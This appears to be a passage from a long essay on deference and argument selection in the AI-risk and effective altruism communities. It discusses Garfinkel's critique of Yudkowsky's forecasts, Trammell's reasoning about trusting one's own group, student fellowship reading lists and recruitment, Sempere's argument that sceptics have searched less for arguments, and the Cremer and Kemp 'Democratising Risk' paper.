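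Bourgon explained that MIRI no longer expected anyone to solve alignment in time, but that the public had given it some hope. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, policymakers and ordinary people took extinction risk more seriously than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in *TIME*, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Bourgon thought non-specialists' reactions had been "pretty reasonable".

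A short magazine article does badly on Vaughan's tests of breadth and depth, so its reception counts somewhat against the fidelity norm. But MIRI itself judged that people reacted reasonably, and it may have been inclined to find agreement reasonable. The public had also changed by 2023, and a similar article might have been received less well in 2018. Still, MIRI had underestimated its audience, and an organisation that avoids mass media is slow to discover that kind of mistake.

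The new strategy did not settle old questions about scrutiny. One commenter asked why MIRI published its main views on LessWrong if it wanted to persuade decision-makers. Another replied that journals were too slow and that LessWrong posts often reached decision-makers anyway. A critic answered that MIRI had held these views for decades, so slow journals could hardly be the obstacle.

MIRI did publish a dissent in a footnote to the same update. One staff member would have kept more of the effort on research, to persuade laboratories, regulators and scientific advisers with technical and preferably empirical arguments. MIRI's researchers also disagreed about when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, would arrive. In a poll in autumn 2023, their median estimate was nine years. Most expected it within ten, but one said 52. A poll like this is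 better evidence of how far people agree than a joint statement is, though it does not show which of them had deferred to colleagues.

### Garfinkel's examination of Yudkowsky's record

In April 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay, now known as "Death with Dignity", in which he treated human extinction from AI as virtually certain. Two months later Ben Garfinkel argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that readers should not defer to Yudkowsky about this risk more than to any other smart person who had spent a long time on the subject.

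Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, thought AI risk might deserve more attention than any other existential risk, and he recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments. But he worried that exaggerated estimates would draw effort away from other risks, frighten people needlessly and make the community look irrational. He worried most about newcomers, who might not know how widely views in the field differed. He gave six examples of what he considered overconfidence, and called them "cherry-picked" in a heading.

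The oldest example concerns nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and machines atom by atom. In an essay last revised in 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that it would arrive by 2010. He considered its deliberate misuse virtually certain, and hoped that superintelligent AI would come first. Garfinkel chose this example because it resembles Yudkowsky's current forecast that an emerging technology will soon kill everyone. Garfinkel's critics thought it unfair to hold an essay by a twenty-year-old against Yudkowsky, and one compared it to digging up someone's schoolwork. Garfinkel replied that few people that age found an organisation and devote years of their life to such a belief.

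Garfinkel next cited the forecast that Yudkowsky's own small team might build AI. In 2001 the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, expected its final system to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* quotes the forecast more fully, including the qualification that it was "only a guess, and heavily contingent on funding levels". The forecast was wrong, but the qualification makes it less overconfident than it looks in Garfinkel's version. The institute also planned a programming language, Flare, and promised that it would solve problems no other language realistically could. Garfinkel took this as a sign that Yudkowsky overrated his own insights, though he admitted that he had not properly read the institute's main papers on AI design.

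The third example is Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky's typical scenario was "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team with a few deep insights and modest computing power writes a program that improves itself until it transforms the world. When pressed on the size of the jump, he suggested that economic output could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week. Hanson put more weight on computing power and data.

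Garfinkel found little support for such an extreme forecast. Yudkowsky argued that a person's genetic code fits in less than a gigabyte, that the brain doesn't look very complicated compared with an operating system, that a small change in architecture separates humans from chimpanzees, and that natural selection, a simple process, produced the human mind. These observations suggest that a compact program may be enough to produce intelligence. They don't show that a small team would find it, or that it would need little computing power to run. The part of the forecast about computing power has held up badly, since progress has depended on enormous amounts of it. It is still an open question whether AI will at some point advance very suddenly.

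Two more examples concern the strength of arguments. Yudkowsky recalled putting the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s, and his public writing suggested that he considered the case for doom tight. Garfinkel thought it had important gaps, especially in its reliance on a sudden leap in AI capability. He also criticised Yudkowsky's use of coherence arguments. These start from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that anyone whose preferences are consistent in certain ways acts as if maximising some numerical measure of value. Some people inferred from this that advanced AI would relentlessly pursue a goal. The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that almost any behaviour maximises something, so the theorem alone predicts very little.

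Finally, Garfinkel complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this record into account. Yudkowsky had disavowed his work from before 2003, but mostly because it had overlooked the difficulty of alignment. Bourgon likewise writes in a history of MIRI that Yudkowsky set out to build superhuman AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality, and then concluded that he was completely wrong. Yudkowsky therefore admitted a very large error, but not the habit of overconfidence that Garfinkel was criticising.

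The six examples vary a good deal in strength. The forecasts about nanotechnology and the institute's own AI clearly failed, but both come from the same few years of Yudkowsky's youth. The Hanson debate is a partial failure. The complaints about early arguments and coherence depend on whether Garfinkel's criticisms of them are right, and one commenter thought Yudkowsky's views on both coherence and sudden progress were "most likely correct". Garfinkel answered the charge that his clearest cases were old by pointing out, fairly, that only old predictions have had time to fail unambiguously. But most prolific forecasters have made some embarrassing predictions, so showing that Yudkowsky is unusual would require searching other forecasters' records just as hard.

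### Evidence that people were deferring

A poor record matters only if people rely on the person who has it. The best evidence that people relied on Yudkowsky is the reaction to his essay "Death with Dignity", which provoked intense discussion although it contained no substantial new arguments. Garfinkel could not imagine it having nearly as large an effect if someone else had written it, and concluded that many readers were responding to the fact that Yudkowsky held this view.

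This is plausible, but the size of a reaction doesn't measure deference. Some readers may have responded to the bleak tone, or to the news that a founder of the field had lost hope, without changing their own estimates. A survey of the same people before and after the essay could have shown whether their estimates changed. Garfinkel also reported worrying anecdotes about newcomers, and had heard people cite Yudkowsky's reputation as one reason for their views.

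Joey (2022), in *Deference Culture in EA*, reported similar deference in the wider movement. Joey had frequent conversations with highly involved effective altruists who deferred on major topics, including which cause to work on and which career to choose, without investigating them personally. A reader disagreed and said they had noticed little deference except among students and recent graduates who were too attached to the idea of working for EA organisations. Both accounts could be right if people defer heavily when they arrive and less as they learn, but a movement that recruits mainly students would then contain a lot of deference at any given time.

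The post's reception also bears on whether people were penalized for criticism. One commenter was a bit confused that the forum's rules allowed such an article about a named person, and others replied that banning such articles would do more damage than publishing them. The post stayed up, and prominent researchers disputed it at length.

### Ngo's reply and Garfinkel's corrections

Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, agreed that many people relied too heavily on Yudkowsky and that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident, but he still thought most effective altruists should give Yudkowsky's views more weight. In his opinion, Garfinkel had tested the wrong ability, calibration, which means matching confidence to outcomes so that things one calls 90% likely happen about nine times in ten. Ngo thought that finding the right ideas to consider matters more on a new and difficult subject, and that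 a few people produce most of those ideas. He argued that anyone who makes big claims early will get some wrong, and that cautious people may have cleaner records because they never claimed anything important.

Ngo wanted people to correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then take his general outlook seriously. Another commenter suggested accepting that "we're probably doomed" without accepting a 99% chance of it. This commenter thought Yudkowsky had been the best person in the world to listen to on AI risk from about 2004 to 2014, but later added that the philosopher Nick Bostrom might have been slightly better.

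Garfinkel replied that having original ideas and giving reliable probabilities are different skills. The first person to take an unpopular theory seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. They may be attached to the theory, and may have adopted it early because they were overconfident. By 2022 almost everyone in these communities agreed that AI risk deserved attention, so the open question was whether the risk was nearer 5% or 99%, and calibration matters a great deal in answering it.

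Ngo also cited the movement's shift towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade as better evidence than anything in Garfinkel's post. This is the weakest part of his reply. The shift counts in Yudkowsky's favour if people changed their minds because they examined the arguments, but it adds little evidence beyond his own opinion if they did so because they trusted him. Garfinkel's complaint was that too many people had relied on that trust.

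Shah pointed out that exact probabilities can matter a lot for decisions. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, preventing an extinction-level pandemic makes a lasting difference in only one future in 10,000. At 95% it does so in one in 20, and at 50% in one in two. Shah had heard the 99.99% figure only second-hand, and others in the discussion guessed that Yudkowsky's estimate was lower. But even a rise from 50% to 95% makes preventing the pandemic ten times less valuable.

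Ngo answered that people should not defer to others on one probability at a time. He preferred to imagine a parliament in which each worldview (a person's whole picture of the problem and what to do about it) has a faction that receives some votes and bargains for what it cares about most. Yudkowsky's faction might win a share of the curriculum for promising researchers, but it would not cancel all work on pandemics. Shah agreed that the model was reasonable, but noted that cutting a faction's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 would still move a fifth of the resources. People using Ngo's model therefore still have to decide how much to trust Yudkowsky, which was Garfinkel's original subject.

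After the discussion, Garfinkel published corrections to his post. He had concluded that Yudkowsky's mixed record at least cancelled out his long experience and early insights, but had done little to show how to weigh them. He agreed that this left his central claim "importantly under-supported", and said he should either have defended it properly or offered the post simply as evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability.

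He also explained that, while reading old papers and mailing lists, he had formed the impression that a dramatic and overconfident belief had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. He had planned to say so, but realised he couldn't defend his examples as representative and labelled them cherry-picked instead. He said he would now qualify or drop the coherence example because Shah and another commenter had pointed out a more favourable reading. He still thought the record suggested a substantial bias towards dramatic predictions, and that influential thinkers' records deserve public discussion.

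### When deference makes sense

Deferring is often sensible because nobody can investigate everything. Donors who follow a full-time charity evaluator, for example, will usually do better than those who guess. But it is hard to choose whom to follow. Checking an expert's record requires an independent way of knowing what was true, and nobody can yet check a forecast of human extinction. People can still judge the expert's arguments, earlier predictions and how the belief came about.

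In *Ingroup Deference* (2023), Philip Trammell writes that he used to think effective altruists should defer to one another no more than to anyone else, because a group that trusts itself more becomes an echo chamber. He changed his mind partly because the movement seemed to have been ahead of others on Covid and on recent progress in AI. He now thinks one should move towards a group's unusual belief if one knows that its members started with ordinary opinions and then learned something, and away from it if they held the belief from the start.

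His argument uses a theorem Robert Aumann published in 1976. Suppose two people would have the same beliefs if they had the same information, and both revise their beliefs correctly. Suppose also that each knows this about the other, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Then they cannot both know which of them considers an event more likely, because each would treat the other's opinion as evidence and adjust.

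An open disagreement therefore can't persist only because one side knows more. Trammell's example is Mark Zuckerberg, who thinks AI is much less dangerous than Yudkowsky does. Zuckerberg's choice not to defer to Yudkowsky is some evidence against Yudkowsky's view, though people sometimes dismiss Zuckerberg's opinion because he has spent less time on the arguments. Similarly, scholars of Sikhism presumably know the arguments for it best, but most outsiders don't treat the scholars' belief as a reason to convert.

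Knowing the history can still justify siding with a minority. In one of Trammell's models, half the population starts out sceptical of a claim, giving it a probability of 1/3, while the other half starts at 1/2. A researcher then investigates. Her findings have a 1/10 chance of justifying a increase of 1/6 in the probability, a 1/10 chance of justifying a decrease of 1/6, and an 8/10 chance of being uninformative. Afterwards everyone learns that she gives the claim a probability of 1/2.

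She could be a former sceptic who found something or an enthusiast who found nothing. The second is eight times as likely, so an outsider should think there is only a 1/9 chance that she learned anything. The outsider's probability should rise by 1/9 of 1/6, or 1/54. This takes a sceptical outsider from about 33% to 35%, and an enthusiastic one from 50% to 52%. But a friend who knows that she began as a sceptic can infer that she found real evidence. This friend should go to 50% if they began as a sceptic, or to 67% if they began as an enthusiast, even while most of the population disagrees.

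Trammell would give effective altruists' estimates of existential risk from AI only slightly more weight than other people's. He said many members worried about AI before there was much research on it. His impression as an insider, for which he gave no figures, was that later arrivals tended to stay if they found the idea plausible and leave if they found it crazy. He gave much more weight to the movement's belief in very rapid economic growth from AI, because his impression was that people had reached it from ordinary starting points after a lot of research. He expected readers to dispute such judgements.

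Private research makes Trammell's rule harder to apply. MIRI's leaders became more pessimistic after they seriously tried to solve alignment and failed, which is a kind of learning. But someone who can't see what they tried can't tell how much the failure reveals about alignment and how much about one unusual approach.

A commenter on Trammell's post rejected blending one's own probabilities with other people's before deciding what to do. In their example, you give a plan a 90% chance of earning $1,000, while experts give it a 10% chance of earning $100. If you trust both views equally and average the probabilities and payoffs separately, you get a 50% chance of $550, worth $275. Averaging the plan's expected values under the two views, $900 and $10, gives $455 instead.

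The warning against the first calculation is right, because that calculation ignores that the plan earns more on the view that also makes success more likely. Trammell replied that ordinary probabilities can handle such cases. His example was an object sticking out of the ground that might be a treasure chest or a boulder, where the chest would be both easier to dig up and worth more. In the commenter's case, giving each view a 50% chance of being correct also yields $455, as long as each view's probability of success is paired with that view's payoff. People can therefore combine opinions if they first work out what each one implies separately.

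### Counting one judgement five times

Keeping opinions separate also prevents a simpler mistake. Suppose you give some disaster a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9. Five judges each study different evidence, and each judge's view is strong enough evidence to triple your odds. Tripling five times multiplies the odds by 243, which brings them to 27 to 1, or a probability of about 96%.

Now suppose that only the first judge studied anything and the other four copied her. Her view triples the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%, and the four copies add no evidence. An observer who sees five worried experts and assumes they worked separately will still arrive at 96%.

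To avoid this, each judge can report two numbers: an independent view and a final view that accounts for everyone else's. In the table, the judges also begin at 10%, and in the first case they compare notes before giving their final views.

| Case | Independent views | Final views | Right answer for the observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five judges study separate evidence | 25% for all five | 96% for all five | 96% |
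| One judge studies and four copy her | 25% for the first, 10% for the others | 25% for all five | 25% |

The observer should combine only the independent views. In the second case, four of them are still at 10%, which shows that those judges found no evidence of their own. Recording the independent views separately also prevents an error in the first case, where each final view of 96% already includes all five judgements. An observer who treated the five final views as separate evidence would count each judgement five times and reach odds of about 94 billion to one.

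Giving both numbers takes honesty and some courage. Garfinkel thought that people often defer without noticing, and so report a borrowed opinion as their own. Ngo worried that people who state their independent views in public look overconfident beside those who have already adjusted their views towards the crowd's. If readers then trust the more cautious people, they defer to people who are themselves deferring, and the original thinkers lose influence.

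Separate reporting also can't remove overlap in the evidence. If all five judges read the same book and found it convincing, each could truthfully report an independent view of 25%, but a flaw in the book would mislead all of them. The right answer would then lie between 25% and 96%, and closer to 25% the more their judgements depended on the book.

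## Student groups, reading lists and the selection of arguments

Many newcomers to AI risk started from the same texts. In the early 2020s, students often learned about the subject in an introductory fellowship, a discussion course that local groups ran from a set reading list. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Introduction to Effective Altruism* has eight sessions, and students spend two to two and a half hours preparing for each. Effective Altruism Hungary ran the programme under the Centre's name, and EA NUS, a group in Singapore, opened its own syllabus with the same paragraphs.

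The keenest students went on to conversations, conferences and retreats. Dave Banerjee took the fellowship at Columbia University. Three months after getting involved, he flew to San Francisco for EA Global, had about thirty one-to-one conversations, and then attended a retreat for people building longtermist groups. By the end of the retreat, he considered AI safety the most important cause. He then led Columbia's group for a year, resigned, and explained why in the post *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (Banerjee, 2023). Nearly all of these activities were of the kind that the fidelity model recommends for spreading ideas.

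### What students read

CEA suggests in the syllabus's introduction that students ask what evidence would convince them they were wrong, and the required reading for the first session includes Julia Galef's talk on why people think they are right when they aren't. But specific criticisms tend to come later or in the optional lists. In the second session, students must read two pieces, fifteen minutes in all, on how much charities differ in effectiveness. Four criticisms of such estimates appear under "More to explore" and would take another 103 minutes. One is that charities usually don't differ astronomically, a rebuttal that students who did only the required reading would miss.

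*7. What do you think?*, the seventh week's chapter in the movement's online handbook, encourages readers to look up some of the strongest counterarguments. It includes a piece on forming independent impressions and one recent critique of EA, which a local group's version, also called *What do you think?*, lists as "Notes on Effective Altruism". The optional readings in the EA Handbook's *More to explore on 'What do you think?'* (2022) include a response to EA by Iason Gabriel and an article by Robert Wiblin denying that the movement neglects systemic change. Another edition's criticism chapter, *Part 7*, adds "Pascal's Mugging", a thought experiment about tiny chances of enormous payoffs.

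Students therefore did meet criticism, some of it serious, but these titles concern EA as a whole or its general way of reasoning. None is about a particular step in the argument that AI could cause human extinction, such as whether advanced systems would seek power.

According to a footnote, CEA staff drafted the curriculum, took comments from community members, experts and facilitators, and tried to make the readings match the "(significant) diversity of views on these topics within effective altruism". This is a reasonable way to represent a movement to newcomers, but it is a flawed way to find out what is true because it gives no weight to people who heard the argument about AI, thought it was wrong and never joined.

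Current AI safety courses spend far more time on AI. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is an eight-week reading group with sessions on capability trends, deception, threat models, oversight, interpretability and governance, but none devoted to objections. Session titles are limited evidence of what students read, since a session on power-seeking may well include sceptical readings. Much of the material also now concerns experiments that students can check. BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, a 25-hour course, gives 80 minutes to whether AI progress will accelerate further and 35 to ranking the threats. None of its first four units is devoted to the case that people exaggerate those threats.

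Experts still disagree widely about extinction from AI, so the omission is harder to defend than leaving the question of whether rivers flood out of a course on flood defences. One participant in an earlier course, AGI Safety Fundamentals, wished it had contained more counterarguments, and had heard that Stanford's group had changed its version to add some. Suitable material exists, some of it by insiders. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, for example, sets out the case for existential risk step by step so that readers can see where it might fail.

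### Who stayed and who left

The best-known complaint about student recruitment came from Theo Hawking (2022), in *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*. The post explains why Hawking and several friends had kept their distance from EA. One friend raised objections in the first session of a fellowship. The organisers thanked him, gave no satisfying answers and then built on the claims he had disputed. Another liked the ideas but felt she couldn't half-join. Hawking also objected to organisers who introduced EA by reading from a script, or logged their conversations with students in a database without asking.

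Hawking blamed organisers' belief that their job was to produce "highly engaged" effective altruists, who are easy to count, unlike the critics whom organisers put off. He imagines two students. Alice has heard many strange ideas argued well, so she suspends judgement and disputes the assumptions. Bob is looking for a purpose, finds the arguments persuasive and wouldn't know how to tell if they were wrong. An organiser with that target will spend more time on Bob. Each group loses only a few students like Alice this way, but students like Bob become organisers and recruit the next year's students.

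More accurate teaching would not solve this. Hawking welcomed efforts to get organisers to develop their own understanding of AI safety so they could convey it with higher fidelity, but pointed out that people also leave for reasons unrelated to how well an organiser understands AI. If Alice leaves in the first week because nobody answered her, she won't hear the explanation of AI risk in the sixth week, however good it is.

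All of this rests on anecdotes and on a model that Hawking called speculative. In the comments, a Cambridge organiser reported that people at a nearby stall at a freshers' fair had overheard roughly ten groups of three calling EA a cult. That is about 30 of the 2,000 to 3,000 people who passed, though it leaves out anyone who thought so without saying it. Another commenter was unwilling to change course over a few sarcastic teenagers, and described Alice and Bob as "the merest speculation". One could just as easily invent a sceptic who joins and a believer who doesn't. Hawking had suggested offering pizza to students who had dropped out in return for their feedback, which would have been a cheap way to start gathering evidence.

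Members took the criticism well, at least in public. The forum's page *Criticism of the effective altruism community* lists the post with 595 points and 132 comments. However, Hawking was asking for better recruitment and did not dispute that AI is dangerous.

Banerjee recalls asking participants in the last week of a fellowship he led to name the most pressing problem. One chose climate change, two chose global health and two chose AI safety. He encouraged the two who chose AI safety to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced fellowships, but didn't follow up with the other three. A commenter observed that two out of five is not strong evidence of groupthink. That is true of the students' opinions, but Banerjee's selective follow-up is more telling.

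Banerjee thought something had probably gone wrong if a student with no background in AI left the course convinced that AI safety was the top priority. Another commenter asked whether people also need a background in climate science before they can make climate change their top priority. The commenter who had questioned the two-out-of-five figure said a fairer test would be whether students can explain their reasons in their own words.

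He also worried about retreats, where a newcomer spends several days hearing confident claims about unfamiliar subjects, has no time to look up the counterarguments, and would feel awkward contradicting the hosts. This matches his own experience in California. Yet when he hosted a retreat for new members from Columbia, Cornell, NYU and the University of Pennsylvania, he failed to convince any of them to take EA seriously. He also suspected that he was overestimating how much facilitators influence people, and that those who became highly engaged mostly arrived with similar worldviews. Both points suggest that the groups attracted like-minded people more than they changed people's views.

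Groups can still become uniform if people who disagree leave. Every highly engaged effective altruist Banerjee knew had settled on AI safety, apart from people who were already committed to animal welfare or had a strong background in biology. He thought that students who liked the early weeks on global health and animals, but rejected the later ones on existential risk, might conclude that they didn't belong. A student from another university described leaving a group for similar reasons, and felt certain they could get money from CEA by pretending to prioritise AI. The student never tried it, so this is evidence of how the incentives looked to them, not of how CEA made its decisions.

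The head of CEA's university groups team replied that her team shared many of these worries. She said the team most often refused to support a group because its organisers agreed with the ideas without understanding the arguments, and that interviewers tested applicants with counterarguments. She defended retreats as a rare chance to think about large questions, but advised people to stay in other communities that could challenge their views. Her account is also testimony, and nobody in the exchange had figures on what students believed before, during and after a fellowship.

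### Sempere's case about arguments

A group that loses its sceptics can still keep their arguments if someone has written them down. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (January 2023), the forecaster Nuño Sempere argued that this hadn't happened enough. He wrote that a small, intelligent community had spent years producing convincing arguments that AI was dangerous, and that no community had put the same effort into looking for arguments against. Sempere put the chance of doom at about 10%, and was criticising people who thought a catastrophe within their lifetimes was at least 70% or 80% likely.

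He quoted a discussion among members of his forecasting group, Samotsvety, in which one of them compared AI risk to Christian apologetics. Far more people work full-time on defending Christianity than on refuting it, so a fair-minded visitor will find that the defenders have an answer to everything. Similarly, an engineer who thinks AI progress is slow will probably go back to engineering. If asked for her objection, she may give a weak one that the community answered long ago, though she might make a much stronger case if she had to work on it for years. The forecaster added that defenders of evolution had similar collections of answers to creationists. An imbalance of effort therefore makes beating the available objections weaker evidence for a view than it seems, but doesn't show that the view is false.

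Personal conversation can make the imbalance worse. Sempere had heard advocates say that newcomers each had their own reason for rejecting AI doom, and that one could persuade them only by discussing those reasons individually. A newcomer with one objection then faces an advocate who has practised answering all of them. Each newcomer loses the argument separately, and nobody considers the objections together. In Vaughan's model, being able to adapt a message to the listener is a strength of conversation, but it also helps the advocate more than the listener.

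Sempere supported his argument with some testimony but did not estimate the hours that each side had spent. The testimony concerns ESPR, a rationality camp for young people, and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which had organised the camp until 2019. He thought that isolating people from their normal lives made them more receptive to strange ideas, whether right or wrong, and quoted a CFAR co-founder who had left and now accused the organisation of luring participants into fear of AI. But someone who had worked on CFAR's workshops wrote under Banerjee's post that they had never heard staff discuss applying the techniques to AI safety. Sempere did not expect his experience to generalise, and warned that he might be arguing against a worldview from 2016 to 2019 that nobody still held.

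### Why perfect summaries can mislead

Fidelity does not protect readers here, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are ten good arguments that some danger is real and ten that it is not, all independent and equally strong. Each argument for the danger doubles a reader's odds that it is real, and each argument against halves them. A reader who starts at 50% and hears all twenty should end at 50%.

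If a large group searches for arguments in favour and finds nine of the ten, while a few part-time sceptics find only three of theirs, a careful editor may write a flawless summary of all twelve. The reader then doubles her odds nine times and halves them three times, which leaves six doublings, or odds of 64 to 1. She is now 98% confident, although nobody has told her anything false or left out any qualifications.

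Accurate summaries of arguments pass on any existing imbalance at full strength, so worse summaries might have helped her. If poor journalism had weakened every argument so that it moved her odds by a factor of only 1.2, she would have ended at about 3 to 1, or 75%, which is closer to the right answer. This doesn't justify bad reporting, because real journalism doesn't weaken both sides evenly.

She could correct for the imbalance if she knew how thorough each search had been. If the nine arguments found in favour were 90% of those that exist, and the three found against were 30%, she could infer that there are ten on each side and should return to 50%. In practice nobody knows these percentages. If she wrongly believed that the sceptics had found 60% of their arguments, she would infer that only five exist against and stay at 97%.

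### Replies to Sempere

The longest reply came from a commenter who worked on research communications at MIRI. He argued that unequal effort matters less as a debate gets older, since finding the thousandth argument changes much less than finding the tenth. By 2023 people had been arguing about AI risk for decades, and a reader could look up the main points on both sides and judge them directly.

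To test this with the same example, suppose that with each unit of effort a side finds a tenth of the arguments it is still missing, and that advocates always put in ten times as much effort as sceptics. The table gives the average number of arguments each side will have found, and the view a reader who hears all of them will reach.

| Effort by sceptics | Effort by advocates | Arguments found against | Arguments found for | Reader's confidence in the danger |
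|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.0 | 6.5 | 98% |
| 5 | 50 | 4.1 | 9.9 | 98% |
| 20 | 200 | 8.8 | 10.0 | 70% |
| 40 | 400 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 53% |

The reply is right in the long run, because both sides eventually run out of arguments to find. But the distortion lasts until the weaker side has also searched thoroughly, no matter how long the stronger side has searched. The commenter himself thought that people might have put more effort into arguing against AI risk than for it, but that this effort was shallower, the kind people put into winning an argument at the water-cooler. If some objections take years of full-time work to find, decades of casual dismissal won't uncover them. New kinds of AI system also give both sides new arguments to look for. Sempere pointed out that many of the early arguments were about imagined systems quite unlike modern deep learning.

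The same commenter believed that the wider culture pushed in the opposite direction. Machine learning researchers greatly outnumbered people worried about extinction and had reasons to deny that their work was dangerous, and academics had reasons to avoid a subject that was hard to publish on. MIRI had begun among technology enthusiasts with the aim of building advanced AI quickly, and had lost an early donor, Peter Thiel, when it became pessimistic. This history is good evidence that MIRI did not adopt its pessimism to please its friends or funders. It is weaker evidence that careful counterarguments existed, because people who avoid a subject don't produce careful objections to it. A newcomer might hear well-prepared arguments inside the community and only ridicule outside it.

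Sempere replied that nobody drew a salary from a "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute". The commenter answered with a list he had published of reasons to worry less. He warned that if Sempere treated a long case for doom as filtered evidence, and a balanced list as proof that its author wasn't really worried, no honest pessimist could persuade him. Sempere had acknowledged in his post that he might have got himself into this position. He said that experiments, mathematical proofs and his own observation of AI models could still change his mind, and that he would discount only the vaguer arguments. That rule seems sensible because an experiment can fail regardless of who funds it, although people still choose which experiments to run.

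Some readers thought they had already made the correction. A staff member at 80,000 Hours found the arguments for high risk fairly persuasive but lowered their estimate to about 5% because of worries like Sempere's. A sceptic wondered whether 5% was a polite way of saying "can't rule it out", and asked why nobody gave figures such as 0.1%. The staff member also noted that if everyone discounts the most worried people, those people have an incentive to exaggerate.

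Sempere suggested that 80,000 Hours' career calls might raise some of the same concerns as the camp, though he had little experience of them and did not think they had gone as badly wrong. One of the organisation's advisers rejected the idea that the job involved charismatic persuasion. The adviser described giving reasons and levels of confidence, asking questions that helped people clarify their own views, and trying to stop people from deferring when they shouldn't. This answers the charge that advisers pressure people, but they can still pass on a one-sided set of arguments without doing so.

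### Recruiting a few very able people

The groups in these accounts were mostly at highly selective universities, and critics called the movement elitist. There was a serious case for concentrating on a few people. Hawking, though critical of how groups recruited, thought that one person working on AI safety was worth more than a hundred machine learning researchers who merely found it important. A commenter on Banerjee's post argued that a global poverty charity can pay people outside the movement to hand out bed nets, but that work on existential risk needed people who cared enough to figure out for themselves what to do. Paying outsiders for that work, the commenter said, tended to buy work that only sounded good. On the choice of university, the Cambridge organiser observed that many students there go on to have influence in politics and business.

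Someone replied that the comparison with bed nets could distort the movement. If recruiting works better for existential risk than for poverty, groups will recruit for existential risk, and their membership will fill up with people who prioritise it, whether or not it deserves priority. An observer who later counts how many members favour each cause will mistake the effect of recruitment for evidence about which cause matters more.

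Hawking suspected that quick recruitment also put off people with the skills the EA movement most lacked. When EA leaders listed those skills, they put government and policy expertise, management, setting priorities, founding organisations and social skills above technical expertise in AI. Someone who is good at setting priorities will probably not accept a new set of them after one talk. Paying student organisers did little to broaden the intake either. Banerjee called his own pay for running a student club outrageous, and said that most organisers came from wealthy families and didn't need the money. He wanted it to go to students who did.

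*EA culture is special we should proceed with intentionality* (2022) warned that visibly lavishing attention on the "best of the best" in the search for rare talent fosters "a culture of elitism and exclusion", while general community building can earn a reputation for frivolous spending and attract people for the wrong reasons. Cheaper courses avoid some of these problems. BlueDot Impact, for example, now runs free online courses in groups of about eight.

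Choosing people for their ability can narrow a debate when recruiters treat quick agreement as a sign of ability. Otherwise it need not, since very able people include the best critics. Hawking argued that a few researchers with unusually good judgement do most of the valuable work in AI safety, so a group that sacrifices judgement to get more recruits may be trading "the best for the worst". If that is right, the case for recruiting an elite gives groups a strong reason to keep Alice.

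### Poverty in public, AI at the core

A different complaint concerns the order in which students met the ideas. Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, argues that the movement was always about global poverty for the public and new recruits, but about AI and existential risk for committed members. She traces the latter agenda to transhumanists, who hope to use technology to transcend human limits. In her account, vague phrases such as "doing good" could cover both agendas, and the credibility of the work on poverty helped bring people to AI and existential risk.

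The fellowship fits her description in some ways. CEA's introduction gives global health and biosecurity as examples of the problems students will study, and doesn't mention AI there. The first session's required reading includes "Four Ideas You Already Agree With", and the second session covers poverty. According to Banerjee, the fellowship covers existential risk in the fourth week, longtermism in the fifth and AI in the sixth.

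Concealment is harder to establish, and much of the evidence against it is in Gleiberman's own paper. She describes the agenda as "hidden in plain sight" and cites public posts about it from as early as 2010. In 2012 MacAskill wrote openly that new members tended to start with poverty or animal suffering, and that arguments about existential risk often convinced them later. Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours complained in 2020 that people wrongly thought EA was just about giving money to proven poverty charities. A movement trying to hide its interest in AI would be unlikely to correct people who had missed it. After 2016, 80,000 Hours' public list of top problems put AI first.

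Publishing a reading list openly answers the charge of secrecy, but not every worry about the order of the readings. A student who would never have signed up for a course on extinction may judge the idea differently after five weeks of good discussions with new friends. Teachers of any subject start with familiar material, and they can do so honestly if they say at the outset what the course will cover later. Banerjee felt that he "got duped", but one person's account can't show how common that experience was.

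By Trammell's reasoning, the gradual route could also make members' agreement better evidence, because it brings in people who had no prior sympathy for the idea of dangerous AI. But if most of those who doubted the sixth week's material left, the remaining students will look like converts even though they were inclined to accept the argument from the start. Asking students about AI on the first day and comparing attendance before and after the sixth week would help to distinguish converts from students who were already sympathetic.

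## "Democratising Risk" and the cost of publishing criticism

Cremer's 2020 essay left the movement's ideas about extinction alone, but her next major criticism, *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), challenged them. The paper argued that the study of existential risk relied on ethical beliefs few people hold, and that the public should have more say over which risks humanity takes. Both worked in the field they were criticising, Cremer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They also published a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, saying that senior colleagues had tried to stop the paper. How those colleagues behaved is a separate question from how good the paper was.

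### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp used the term "techno-utopian approach" for the outlook on which they believed Nick Bostrom and others had founded the field. It combines the transhumanist hope of transcending human limits with total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarians want as much well-being in the universe as possible, so they think adding happy people makes it better. Strong longtermists hold that, at least in some situations, we ought to choose whatever we expect to be best for the far future. Someone who accepts all three views will think that humanity would miss out on an enormous amount of value if it never reached a technologically advanced future.

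"Democratising Risk" grants that individual writers differ but says the approach dominates the field. As evidence, it notes that two of Bostrom's papers had 1,046 citations between them in May 2021, while a 2018 paper with an alternative framework had 24. It acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. Bostrom's papers date from 2002 and 2013, so they had much longer to collect citations.

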